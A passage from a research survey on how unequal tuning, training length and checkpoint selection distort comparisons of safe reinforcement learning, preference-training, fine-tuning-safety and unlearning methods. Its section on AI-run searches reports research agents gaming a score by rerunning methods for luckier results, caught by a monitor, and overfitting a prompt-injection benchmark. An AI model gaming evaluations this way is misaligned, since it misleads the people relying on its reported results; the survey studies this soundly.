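The limits were 10 and 25 for the first four tasks, where a robot navigates among hazards, and 25 and 400 for the last four, where it runs under a speed limit. Walker was the only task where the same method won at both limits. On the navigation tasks, the standard update won three of four at a limit of 10, and the controller won three of four at 25, so someone who tested at only one limit would recommend a different method depending on which limit they chose. Some wins mean little, such as the standard update's win on the button task at the stricter limit, where its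 reward of 0.47 was barely better than doing nothing.

Spoor and colleagues trained with 25 values of the fixed multiplier on each task to find the best one, which took 2,000 of their 2,480 runs. They gave the standard update and the controller one configuration each. Despite the larger search, the fixed multiplier won only two of the 16 comparisons and exceeded the limit in seven.

The large search gave little benefit here, partly because they chose the multiplier using noisy estimates of cost. They averaged the costs over seeds, smoothed the resulting curve, and picked the multiplier at which it crossed the limit. Where cost changes steeply with the multiplier, a small error in the curve leads to a large error in cost. On the circle task, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 produced a cost of 4.8, so the policy was more cautious than it needed to be.

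The single configuration also makes the controller's results hard to interpret, as Spoor and colleagues acknowledge. They set its derivative term to zero and its integral gain to 0.0001, while the standard update had a step size of 0.035. If the code follows the paper's formulas, the standard multiplier accumulates violations 350 times as fast, so the table partly compares a fast multiplier with a slow one. In CRAX, changing the controller's proportional gain from 1 to 30 cut PPO-PID's reward on the robot arm from 81.2 to 40.5, so one configuration isn't enough to judge the controller.

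Counting trials is also more complicated for adaptive methods. A multiplier that adjusts itself is tuned within a single run of 35 million steps, while trying 25 fixed values takes 875 million steps per seed. If each approach received 25 trials, the adaptive one would have 25 chances to choose its step size, in addition to its adjustments during each run. If each received the same total number of steps, the runs with a fixed multiplier would have to be far shorter. Neither rule is obviously right, so a paper needs to state which one it used.

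### Borrowed settings

Many papers use a software library's settings for the baseline instead of tuning it. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and explained why they thought it was fair.

Their method, PCRPO, works directly with two gradients: $g_r$, the direction that raises reward, and $g_c$, the direction that lowers cost. If the two are more than 90 degrees apart, each update towards one goal harms the other. PCRPO then removes the conflicting part of each,

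$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c, \qquad g_c^+ = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,$$

and follows their average. A band around the cost limit, called the slack, determines when it does so. Above the band the method only lowers cost, below the band it only raises reward, and inside the band it combines the two gradients.

Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with three baselines from OmniSafe: PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and PCPO. CUP and PCPO project each update back towards the constraint. They trained all four methods for 10 million steps.

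| Setting | CUP | PPO-Lagrangian | PCPO | PCRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, main comparison | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate, second comparison | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Passes over each batch of experience | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |

In Gu and colleagues' main comparison, PCRPO stayed within the limit on two speed-limit tasks where CUP and PPO-Lagrangian did not. In their second comparison, they gave every method a constant learning rate of 0.001 and described the hyperparameters as identical. PCRPO won by a larger margin in that comparison.

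The second comparison adds little. It more than tripled the learning rate of CUP and PPO-Lagrangian to match PCRPO's. The two baselines kept their 40 passes and small batches, so the settings still weren't identical. Testing whether PCRPO is better at any shared learning rate would also have required running PCRPO at 0.0003.

Gu and colleagues defend the main comparison by arguing that OmniSafe's developers had already fine-tuned the baselines, so these methods may perform at their best with the library's settings. The argument has some force because the developers had no stake in PCRPO, and PCRPO's advantage didn't depend on the altered learning rate.

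But the defence assumes that the library's settings suit the new experiment. OmniSafe's own results for these methods use a cost limit of 25. Gu and colleagues also used 25 for the hopping robot, where their defence is strongest, but they used 0.5 for the four-legged Ant. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded this limit, which is 50 times stricter, perhaps because its multiplier was tuned for the looser one. Spoor and colleagues found that the best update rule changed with the limit on most tasks, which makes this explanation a serious possibility.

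Gu and colleagues chose PCRPO's slack separately for each task, while the baselines kept one configuration. The slack extended 0.25 to either side of the limit on Ant, from 9 below the limit up to the limit on the hopping robot, and 300 to either side on a task where a humanoid stands up. The appendix names ten slack schemes. Gu and colleagues count it as an advantage that PCRPO has no multiplier to tune, but the slack is another setting that has to be chosen.

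The comparison with PCPO is the fairest part of the study, because PCPO had the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as PCRPO even in the main experiment. PCPO stayed within the limit on Ant but earned less reward, and it did worse on both measures on the hopping robot. This is reasonable evidence that PCRPO is better than PCPO, although PCPO might also have improved with settings chosen for each task.

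Omi and colleagues provide more general evidence that borrowed settings can mislead. They ran the original code for several algorithms on 49 datasets, using the settings that the original researchers recommended or the closest published ones. They compared the results with those of their own tuned versions, training about 200 policies per algorithm on most datasets. Tuning raised the scores substantially and changed the algorithms' ranking. With the published settings, BCQ, which keeps the agent's actions close to those in the data, beat IQL, which estimates values without considering actions outside the data. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both summary measures. The datasets were remakes of those the original researchers had used, so even a small change of task may make a published setting a poor choice.

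### Preference training

Language-model researchers have had a similar dispute over PPO and DPO. DPO became popular partly because it often beat PPO in academic comparisons, but PPO has more parts and more settings to get wrong. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that three choices mattered most for making PPO work well: rescaling the advantages within each batch, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one. With these choices, PPO beat DPO on all their dialogue and programming tests. The earlier results were therefore due at least partly to how people had run PPO.

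DPO can be undertuned too. In Mahadik and colleagues' 2026 grid of DPO settings, the best and worst settings differed by more than the whole improvement from DPO. A researcher who improves PPO and then compares it with DPO at a default learning rate could repeat the original mistake with the methods swapped.

Similar doubts apply to the many variants of DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) studied ORPO and ASFT, two methods that combine ordinary fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. They gave both methods a separate fine-tuning stage first and added the parameter $\beta$, which DPO already had. These changes raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT, enough to match DPO. Much of the apparent difference between the algorithms therefore came from their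 training stages and available settings. The remaining differences depended mainly on whether a method's loss compares two answers or scores each one separately.

New variants continue to report large gains over DPO. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, propose one called HyPO and report an average relative improvement of 41.2% on two chat benchmarks. HyPO changes one term of the loss, and a worked example shows why a shared setting may not be neutral between the two methods. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability that the model gives the better answer minus the log-probability it gives the worse one, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference for the frozen reference model. The two losses are

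$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They differ only when the reference model prefers the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues give the case $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$, in which the trained model is still wrong but less so than the reference. With $\beta = 1$, DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.12 in the gradient, because the model has already improved on the reference. HyPO gives it 0.73, about six times as much. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.45 and 0.52, and the two methods treat the pair almost alike.

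The size of the difference between HyPO and DPO therefore depends on $\beta$, and the best $\beta$ may differ between the two methods. Yuan and colleagues estimate that even a well-trained reference model prefers the wrong answer in about 45% of pairs, so the difference affects much of the training data. The 41.2% gain is evidence for the new loss only to the extent that DPO's $\beta$ and learning rate were tuned as thoroughly as HyPO's.

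### Searches run by AI

AI agents can now run far larger searches than most research teams could by hand, which makes it easier to tune a new method much more than its baseline. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures in small language models, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and use the resulting score to plan its next attempt. The score combined three to five safety benchmarks, and a separate check excluded methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

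Every method had the same training time, but the baselines involved far less search. One baseline was the model before any of this training, which involved no search. The other was 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, or about four for each of the seven failures they covered. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but never saw a score, so they couldn't use results to revise their ideas. The agents' result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

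The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and warn that taking the maximum of many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about 1.0. Luck can't explain everything, since the agents' top method also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. That shows the training worked, but not that the agents' ideas were better than the researchers' ideas would have been after 150 attempts.

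Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to an equal search. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas, telling the agents to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so much of the human ideas' original disadvantage may have come from the lack of a search. However, the agents were free to abandon the human idea, and in a related experiment on jailbreaks, teams with five different starting ideas had mostly settled on one family of methods by the second half of the run. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of iteration than about the quality of either set of ideas.

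Comparing searches after an equal number of trials can also reveal real differences. On sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Chen and colleagues compared an unrestricted search with searches limited to ordinary fine-tuning. After 150 methods each, the unrestricted search had closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score. The fine-tuning searches had closed 2.9% when the agents could build their own data and 6.0% when they could use only public data. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large. The fine-tuning search that let agents build their own data went on to try more methods than any other search and still finished last.

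Some agents also exploited luck deliberately. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score. One agent described the process as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the flagged methods, which was one of these reruns, reached the top three for its failure. People can do the same by trying extra seeds for a new method and reporting the best result, but an agent that works through the night can make many more attempts.

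A larger search can also fit the benchmark more closely without making the model safer. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data that a model processes), the team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. A baseline with a smaller search has less opportunity to overfit, so the comparison needs a test that neither search used.

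The same problem affects their most ambitious experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With the best set, the model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 chose the data by the score on that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how close it came to matching the released model.

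An agent might also tune one side of a comparison less carefully than the other without saying so, though this is speculation.

Automated search also makes it cheaper to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. At 30 minutes each, 150 trials take 75 hours of processor time. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. A team that can afford this search for its new method can usually afford to repeat it for the baseline, with the same agents, number of attempts and instructions to improve the score.

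## Comparing language models at equal capability

Even after tuning two methods equally thoroughly, a researcher has to decide when to stop training each model. If the purpose of training is to teach a language model a task, a natural stopping point is when it has learned the task. Suppose one method produces a maths model with 50% accuracy and another produces one with 68%. The weaker model may give fewer harmful answers, but someone who needs a maths model would be unlikely to choose it for that reason. Some researchers therefore match models on an outcome, such as task accuracy, before comparing their safety.

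Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives the example of maths problems and offers a geometric explanation. Refusals seem to depend on a small set of directions in the space of weights. At first, the gradients for an unrelated task barely point along those directions, so training looks safe. The training path then curves towards them. If this is right, the damage depends on how far training has gone as well as on the data.

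Many methods now claim to prevent the damage. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in this literature since 2024, with defences that act before, during or after fine-tuning. One of the best known is SafeLoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, designed to repair a model after ordinary LoRA training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of the base model, which only predicts text, from those of the chat model, which has had safety training:

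$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}.$$

The matrix $C$ approximately projects an update onto the directions in which safety training moved the layer. For each layer, SafeLoRA measures the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$, the update that LoRA learned, and $C\,\Delta W$. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, SafeLoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged. The method needs no extra data or training.

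*SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that lowering the threshold changes fewer layers, which preserves what the model learned but limits the gain in safety. Comparing methods on harm alone can therefore favour whichever has the more cautious setting. In one test in *AsFT*, where 5% of the training examples were harmful, SafeLoRA had a harmful score of 1.6% and AsFT had 2.0%. But SafeLoRA's task accuracy was 5.7 points lower, so its small lead on harm is weak evidence that it is the better method.

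### Harm and accuracy over five epochs

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings by task performance, as practitioners do. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion, on five harmless datasets: school maths problems (GSM8k), science questions with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and general instructions (Alpaca). They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, combining two ranks with two choices of layers, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 400 LoRA checkpoints. To test safety, they used 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe content.

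Accuracy rose throughout training for nearly every model and task, so a practitioner would usually pick the last checkpoint. By then, harmfulness had generally fallen from its peak in the first two epochs. Only Llama-1B was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. Qwen-4B, which started with a harmfulness rate of 27%, had become safer. A study that stopped after one or two epochs would have measured models less accurate and more harmful than the ones people would use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

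### What the selection rule changes

They then compared LoRA with SafeLoRA on the four datasets that have checkable answers. For LoRA, they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy across settings and epochs. For SafeLoRA, they made two choices, one for the lowest harmfulness and one for the highest accuracy. These are the results for Llama-8B on GSM8k:

| Model | Checkpoint chosen for | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
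|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| LoRA | Accuracy | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| SafeLoRA | Low harmfulness | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| SafeLoRA | Accuracy | 67.78% | 3.18% |

SafeLoRA appears to lose either most of the benefit of fine-tuning or almost none of it, depending on which checkpoint a paper reports. The safest checkpoint cuts harmful answers by 64% but raises accuracy by only 3.8 points, compared with 22.5 for LoRA. The most accurate checkpoint cuts harmful answers by 54% and scores 0.68 points below LoRA, a difference of nine of the 1,319 test questions. Moving from the safest checkpoint to the most accurate one raises accuracy by 18 points and harmfulness by 0.68 points.

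Comparing the two checkpoints chosen for accuracy is fairer, because both methods follow the same rule and reach nearly the same accuracy. Comparing SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint with LoRA's most accurate one repeats the mismatch between the best and last checkpoints in adversarial training, because only SafeLoRA's checkpoint is chosen for the lowest harmfulness out of 20. LoRA may have had a safer checkpoint with about 50% accuracy, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

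The next table compares the checkpoints chosen by accuracy for every model and dataset. Each entry is SafeLoRA's harmfulness rate minus LoRA's, in percentage points, with the difference in accuracy in parentheses.

| Dataset | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | −4.0 (−3.1) | −3.8 (−0.7) | −1.5 (+6.3) | −1.2 (+4.8) |
| Science10k | −2.5 (−8.0) | +3.1 (−4.1) | −5.8 (+1.5) | +4.0 (−1.8) |
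| ARC | −5.9 (−1.0) | −1.3 (0.0) | −43.0 (−1.0) | −17.1 (+0.8) |
| BoolQ | 0.0 (−0.8) | +2.2 (−0.1) | 0.0 (−0.1) | +1.1 (−0.4) |

SafeLoRA gave fewer harmful answers than LoRA in 15 of the 16 cases when researchers chose its checkpoint for safety, but in 11 when they chose it for accuracy, and in one of those 11 the difference was a negligible 0.02 points. On BoolQ, where the two methods were within a point of each other in accuracy, SafeLoRA had no safety benefit. On Science10k, it made both 8-billion-weight models less accurate and more harmful, but on GSM8k it improved both accuracy and safety for the two Qwen models.

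The largest gains, on ARC, are the least trustworthy, because training on ARC left models answering unsafe prompts with single letters, which the judge often marked as unsafe. SafeLoRA reduced this incoherence, so much of the 43-point drop for Qwen-4B may reflect the model's recovered ability to write sentences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity (how unlikely another language model finds the text) alongside harmfulness, because high perplexity is a sign that the judge may be scoring nonsense.

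The Llama-8B result on GSM8k also depends on the choice of safety benchmark. Among the four sets of unsafe prompts, the model was safer after LoRA training than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. Equal accuracy makes a comparison fairer in one respect, but harm still has to be measured well.

### A baseline with better settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, asked how much of the safety lost when fine-tuning on harmless data is due to poor training settings. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into each weight update. Lower learning rates and larger batches kept the model safer. To check that models trained at lower rates weren't safer only because they had learned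 less, they trained those models for longer and measured their usefulness on MT-Bench, which scores answers to general instructions from 1 to 10.

The model failed to refuse 15.96% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard set, with ordinary settings and 4.62% with the best settings. The table also includes two ways of protecting the model: rehearsal, which mixes safety examples into the training data, and EMA (exponential moving average), which smooths the weights during training to keep them from changing abruptly.

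| Method | Dolly: unsafe | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: unsafe | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Rehearsal | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| EMA | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

On Dolly, rehearsal shows an 11-point safety gain over the ordinary settings. Its safety score differs from the tuned baseline's by only 0.19 points, or one answer out of 520, and the tuned baseline is more useful and needs no safety data. EMA keeps some of its lead against the tuned baseline, but that lead shrinks from 13.3 points to 1.9 on Dolly and from 15.4 to 5.0 on Alpaca.

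Using LoRA can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Kim and colleagues changed all the weights in their main experiments, but in a separate comparison LoRA had an unsafe rate of 3.72% on AdvBench. A defence built on LoRA could therefore have an unsafe rate 12 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning at ordinary settings, even if the defence itself had no effect.

These results show that a fall in the unsafe rate from 16% to 5% is not enough to establish that a defence works, because a researcher can achieve it by changing ordinary settings. Defences may still be useful, since the tuned baseline lost some safety and EMA had a lower unsafe rate in both columns. They might also improve with more tuning. Raising EMA's own setting, the weight on past values, to 0.4 cut the unsafe rate to zero but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29.

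Better settings had drawbacks that did not show up in MT-Bench scores. On complex but harmless prompts, the tuned Llama model scored 74.8, compared with 80.5 at ordinary settings and 80.0 with EMA. Tuning also lowered the Qwen and Phi models' scores, by 8.6 and 5.2 points. Some of the improvement on harmful prompts may therefore come from models refusing too much. Keyword matching can't detect this, since it counts any answer with a typical refusal phrase as safe. The Llama model's gain was also much smaller on jailbreak prompts, where the unsafe rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

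Other evidence also indicates that the learning rate matters. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selected the harmless examples that did the most damage and trained on them at different rates. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at rates above 0.00005. The paper also suggests using a low learning rate as a simple defence, which is reasonable if the model still learns its task.

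### Conflicting results on epochs

Researchers disagree about whether more epochs make a model safer. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier studies with opposite findings. In one, harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs, and in the other it generally rose. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, with five seeds each. Harmfulness rose or stayed at its higher level as training continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, later found the rise and fall described above.

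The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, extra epochs had little effect on the unsafe rate at a high learning rate but reduced it from 15.6% to 8.6% at a lower one. The learning rate can't explain all of the disagreement, because Fraser and colleagues used a low learning rate, 0.00002, and saw no recovery. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high.

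Results also depend on how harm is measured. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with an unsafe request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a judge considered harmful. A model can comply harmlessly, for example by answering a request for an insult with a dull remark about the economy. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-1B, harmfulness often fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose, so both studies' findings about that model could be correct.

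Fraser and colleagues also separated the effect of the training data from the effect of training itself. They had Llama-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers. The questions and number of epochs were the same as before, but the resulting model was much less harmful than the one trained on the original answers, so the length of training alone can't explain the damage. They also warn that if two datasets differ in size and both runs last five epochs, the model with the larger dataset gets more gradient steps, and a difference in safety could come from either the content or the extra steps.

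Training with identical settings can still produce quite different models. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-1B complied with between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. This was the most extreme case, and some of the variation came from randomness in generating the answers. With one run each, two equally good methods could differ by nine points here. SafeLoRA partly avoids this problem because it edits a finished LoRA run, so comparing the same checkpoint before and after the edit cancels the random variation from that training run. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' table doesn't make this comparison, because they chose the two checkpoints separately.

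### Equal distance from the starting model

In preference training, researchers often match models by how far they have moved from the starting model. They usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or KL distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $y$ is an answer that the trained model gives to prompt $x$. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain request half the time and the trained model refuses it 90% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, the KL distance is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The KL distance is zero only if the two models behave identically. Swapping the models changes the result to 0.51 in this example, so it isn't a true distance.

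Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL distance to study what happens when a model trains too long against an imperfect reward model. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The language model trained against a small one with PPO while the researchers tracked its gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed

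$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and then falls as the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

An invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ shows how this can mislead a comparison at equal steps. The gold score is 1.52 at a KL distance of 5 nats, 1.79 at 20 and 0.79 at 100. If a new method has moved 20 nats when training ends and the baseline has moved 100, the new method scores a full point higher. Yet both lie on the same curve, and the baseline reached the new method's score earlier in its run. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a penalty on KL distance to the reward. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so its effect resembled stopping early, though they caution that this result may be sensitive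 to hyperparameters.

Later work made comparisons of reward against KL distance common. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) argues that a slightly higher reward isn't necessarily desirable if it comes with a much larger KL distance, and compares methods by the best reward at each distance, using 22 runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates in place of gold scores. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) drew a whole curve for each method by varying the penalty, and reports that its new method, DAR, earns a higher reward at a lower KL distance on all three datasets.

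*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online methods, which train on answers that the current model generates, with offline methods, which train on a fixed set of answers. It is one of the cleaner comparisons because both methods used the same loss, so only the source of the answers differed. On four datasets, online training generally won more head-to-head comparisons at equal KL distance and reached a higher peak win rate. Tang and colleagues pooled results from many settings for the offline method but kept the settings fixed for the online method. This favoured the offline method, which makes the online method's advantage more convincing.

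Comparing methods at equal KL distance doesn't correct for unequal tuning, as the dispute over PPO and DPO suggests. A badly tuned method can have a poor reward at every distance. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) found that its method, KLQ, and PPO had very similar rewards at each distance, but it used default settings already optimised for PPO. KLQ might have earned higher rewards than PPO if its own settings had been tuned.

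Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL distance to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. The KL distance for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. PPO needed a much larger distance for a similar improvement. Part of the distance may come from changes that don't affect the reward, such as different punctuation. Conversely, a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour.

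A small KL distance can accompany a large change in how often a model refuses. If a model goes from refusing a request 99% of the time to refusing it half the time, the two-answer formula gives a distance of only 1.6 nats. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) links the loss of safety to KL distance over the first few words of an answer, where a model usually either refuses or starts to comply. Two models could therefore have the same total distance but very different refusal rates, depending on which parts of their answers changed. Tang and colleagues' plots still show which method performs better for a given amount of drift, but methods with equal drift may differ in effort and risk.

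### Equal retained ability

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private information, from a trained model without damaging the rest. A method can remove more of the targeted knowledge if it is allowed to damage more of the other knowledge. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares methods after adjusting them to retain about the same amount of other knowledge.

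They measure knowledge by extraction strength. They give the model the beginning of a known answer and count how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it needs before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first 5 of 20, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. A good unlearning method leaves extraction strength low for the targeted knowledge and high for everything else.

To equalise retention, Wang and colleagues mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

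$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the mixture is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the unlearned one. The comparison uses the largest $\alpha$ that keeps extraction strength on the other data above a set share of its original value. The mixture changes smoothly with $\alpha$, whereas changes to a method's training settings often have abrupt effects, and each change requires a new run.

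Before this adjustment, the simplest method, gradient ascent (GA), seems to remove the most. It trains the model to make the targeted answers less likely, but extraction strength falls to nearly zero on both the targeted data and the other data, so the model is useless. NPO (negative preference optimisation), a newer method, removes less and retains more. The table gives the adjusted results for Llama-2-7B when the targets were 5% or 10% of the training data. GD (gradient difference) and GA + KL are versions of gradient ascent that also penalise damage to the other data.

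| Method | Other data, 5% | Targets, 5% | Other data, 10% | Targets, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.774 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| GA | 0.778 | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| GD | 0.743 | 0.339 | 0.777 | 0.098 |
| GA + KL | 0.721 | 0.095 | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.721 | 0.110 | 0.777 | 0.370 |

With 5% targets, GA appears to win before matching but removes almost nothing after it. The two methods were matched only approximately, and GA retained more of the other data than NPO did, so part of the difference could come from a gentler mixture. The 10% result is more decisive, because NPO retained more of the other data than GA and also removed more of the targets. With 1% targets, however, plain GA removed more than NPO on this model when the test used the original questions.

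The adjustment also made the older methods easier to tune, because researchers could rank settings by a single number. GD and GA + KL both removed more than NPO in the 10% test, although earlier studies had often dismissed gradient ascent and its variants as ineffective. Part of the newer method's advantage had come from comparing it with poorly tuned older methods, as had happened with PPO and plain adversarial training.

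### Costs that matching can hide

A serious objection to all these comparisons is that matching models on capability can hide a loss of capability caused by the method, which is part of the method's effect. On Science10k, Llama-1B reached 55.4% accuracy with LoRA, and its best SafeLoRA checkpoint reached 47.4%. If a researcher matched the two at 47%, LoRA would have to stop early or use a worse setting, and the comparison would not show that SafeLoRA had made the higher accuracy unattainable.

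Matching can also hide how much work each method needs to reach the chosen level. Tang and colleagues deliberately left compute out of their comparison, but online training has to generate new answers and train a separate model to judge them. Its advantage at equal KL distance might shrink if both methods used the same amount of compute. Wang and colleagues' adjusted version of GA is usable partly because of its mixing step, so running GA alone would not give the same result.

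A method can also damage a model in ways that the matched measure doesn't detect. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) retested unlearning methods with a broader set of questions, and every method removed less and retained less than the narrower test had suggested. Two models that retain equal amounts on a narrow test may differ on a broader one. Kim and colleagues' tuned model also kept its MT-Bench score on Dolly while getting worse at complex harmless prompts.

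Comparisons at equal training budgets hide drawbacks too. They can favour a defence that learns less, and the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint on GSM8k, for example, would leave the model half-trained. Someone who needs a model with 67% accuracy wants to know which method is safest at that level, and a comparison at equal steps can't show this if one method learns more slowly. Researchers can still show the lost capability by also reporting the highest level each method reached and the training it took.

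Comparing methods at several levels of retained capability also helps. *GRU* (2025) applied Wang and colleagues' adjustment at 85%, 90% and 95% retention, so readers can check whether its advantage depends on how much capability loss they would accept. The choice of level doesn't affect the ranking if one method is safer at every level both can reach. If the ranking changes between levels, the better method depends on how much capability the user needs.

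## How common unequal comparisons are

We found no published count of how often papers on safe reinforcement learning or alignment compare methods with unequal training or tuning. The closest evidence comes from a small audit that measured other things in alignment papers, some audits of other fields, and a few recent safety papers that describe their training in detail. Together, these sources suggest that unequal comparisons are not rare, but they are too limited to show whether the problem affects a fifth of safety papers or four fifths.

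### Unreported, unequal and overturned

An audit could count papers that don't report their budgets, papers whose budgets were unequal, or papers whose conclusions change under equal budgets. These counts are easy to confuse but can differ widely. A paper may leave out its tuning budget even though every method had the same number of trials. Another may fully disclose an imbalance, as the *RobustRLlib* benchmark does for PPO and ATLA. An unequal comparison can still reach the right conclusion, because the new method might have won with equal budgets too.

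Missing information makes the share of unequal comparisons very hard to estimate. Suppose that a fraction $m$ of papers don't report their budgets, and that a fraction $q$ of those that do report them had unequal ones. The overall share $u$ of unequal comparisons then lies somewhere in the range

$$(1-m)\,q \;\le\; u \;\le\; (1-m)\,q + m.$$

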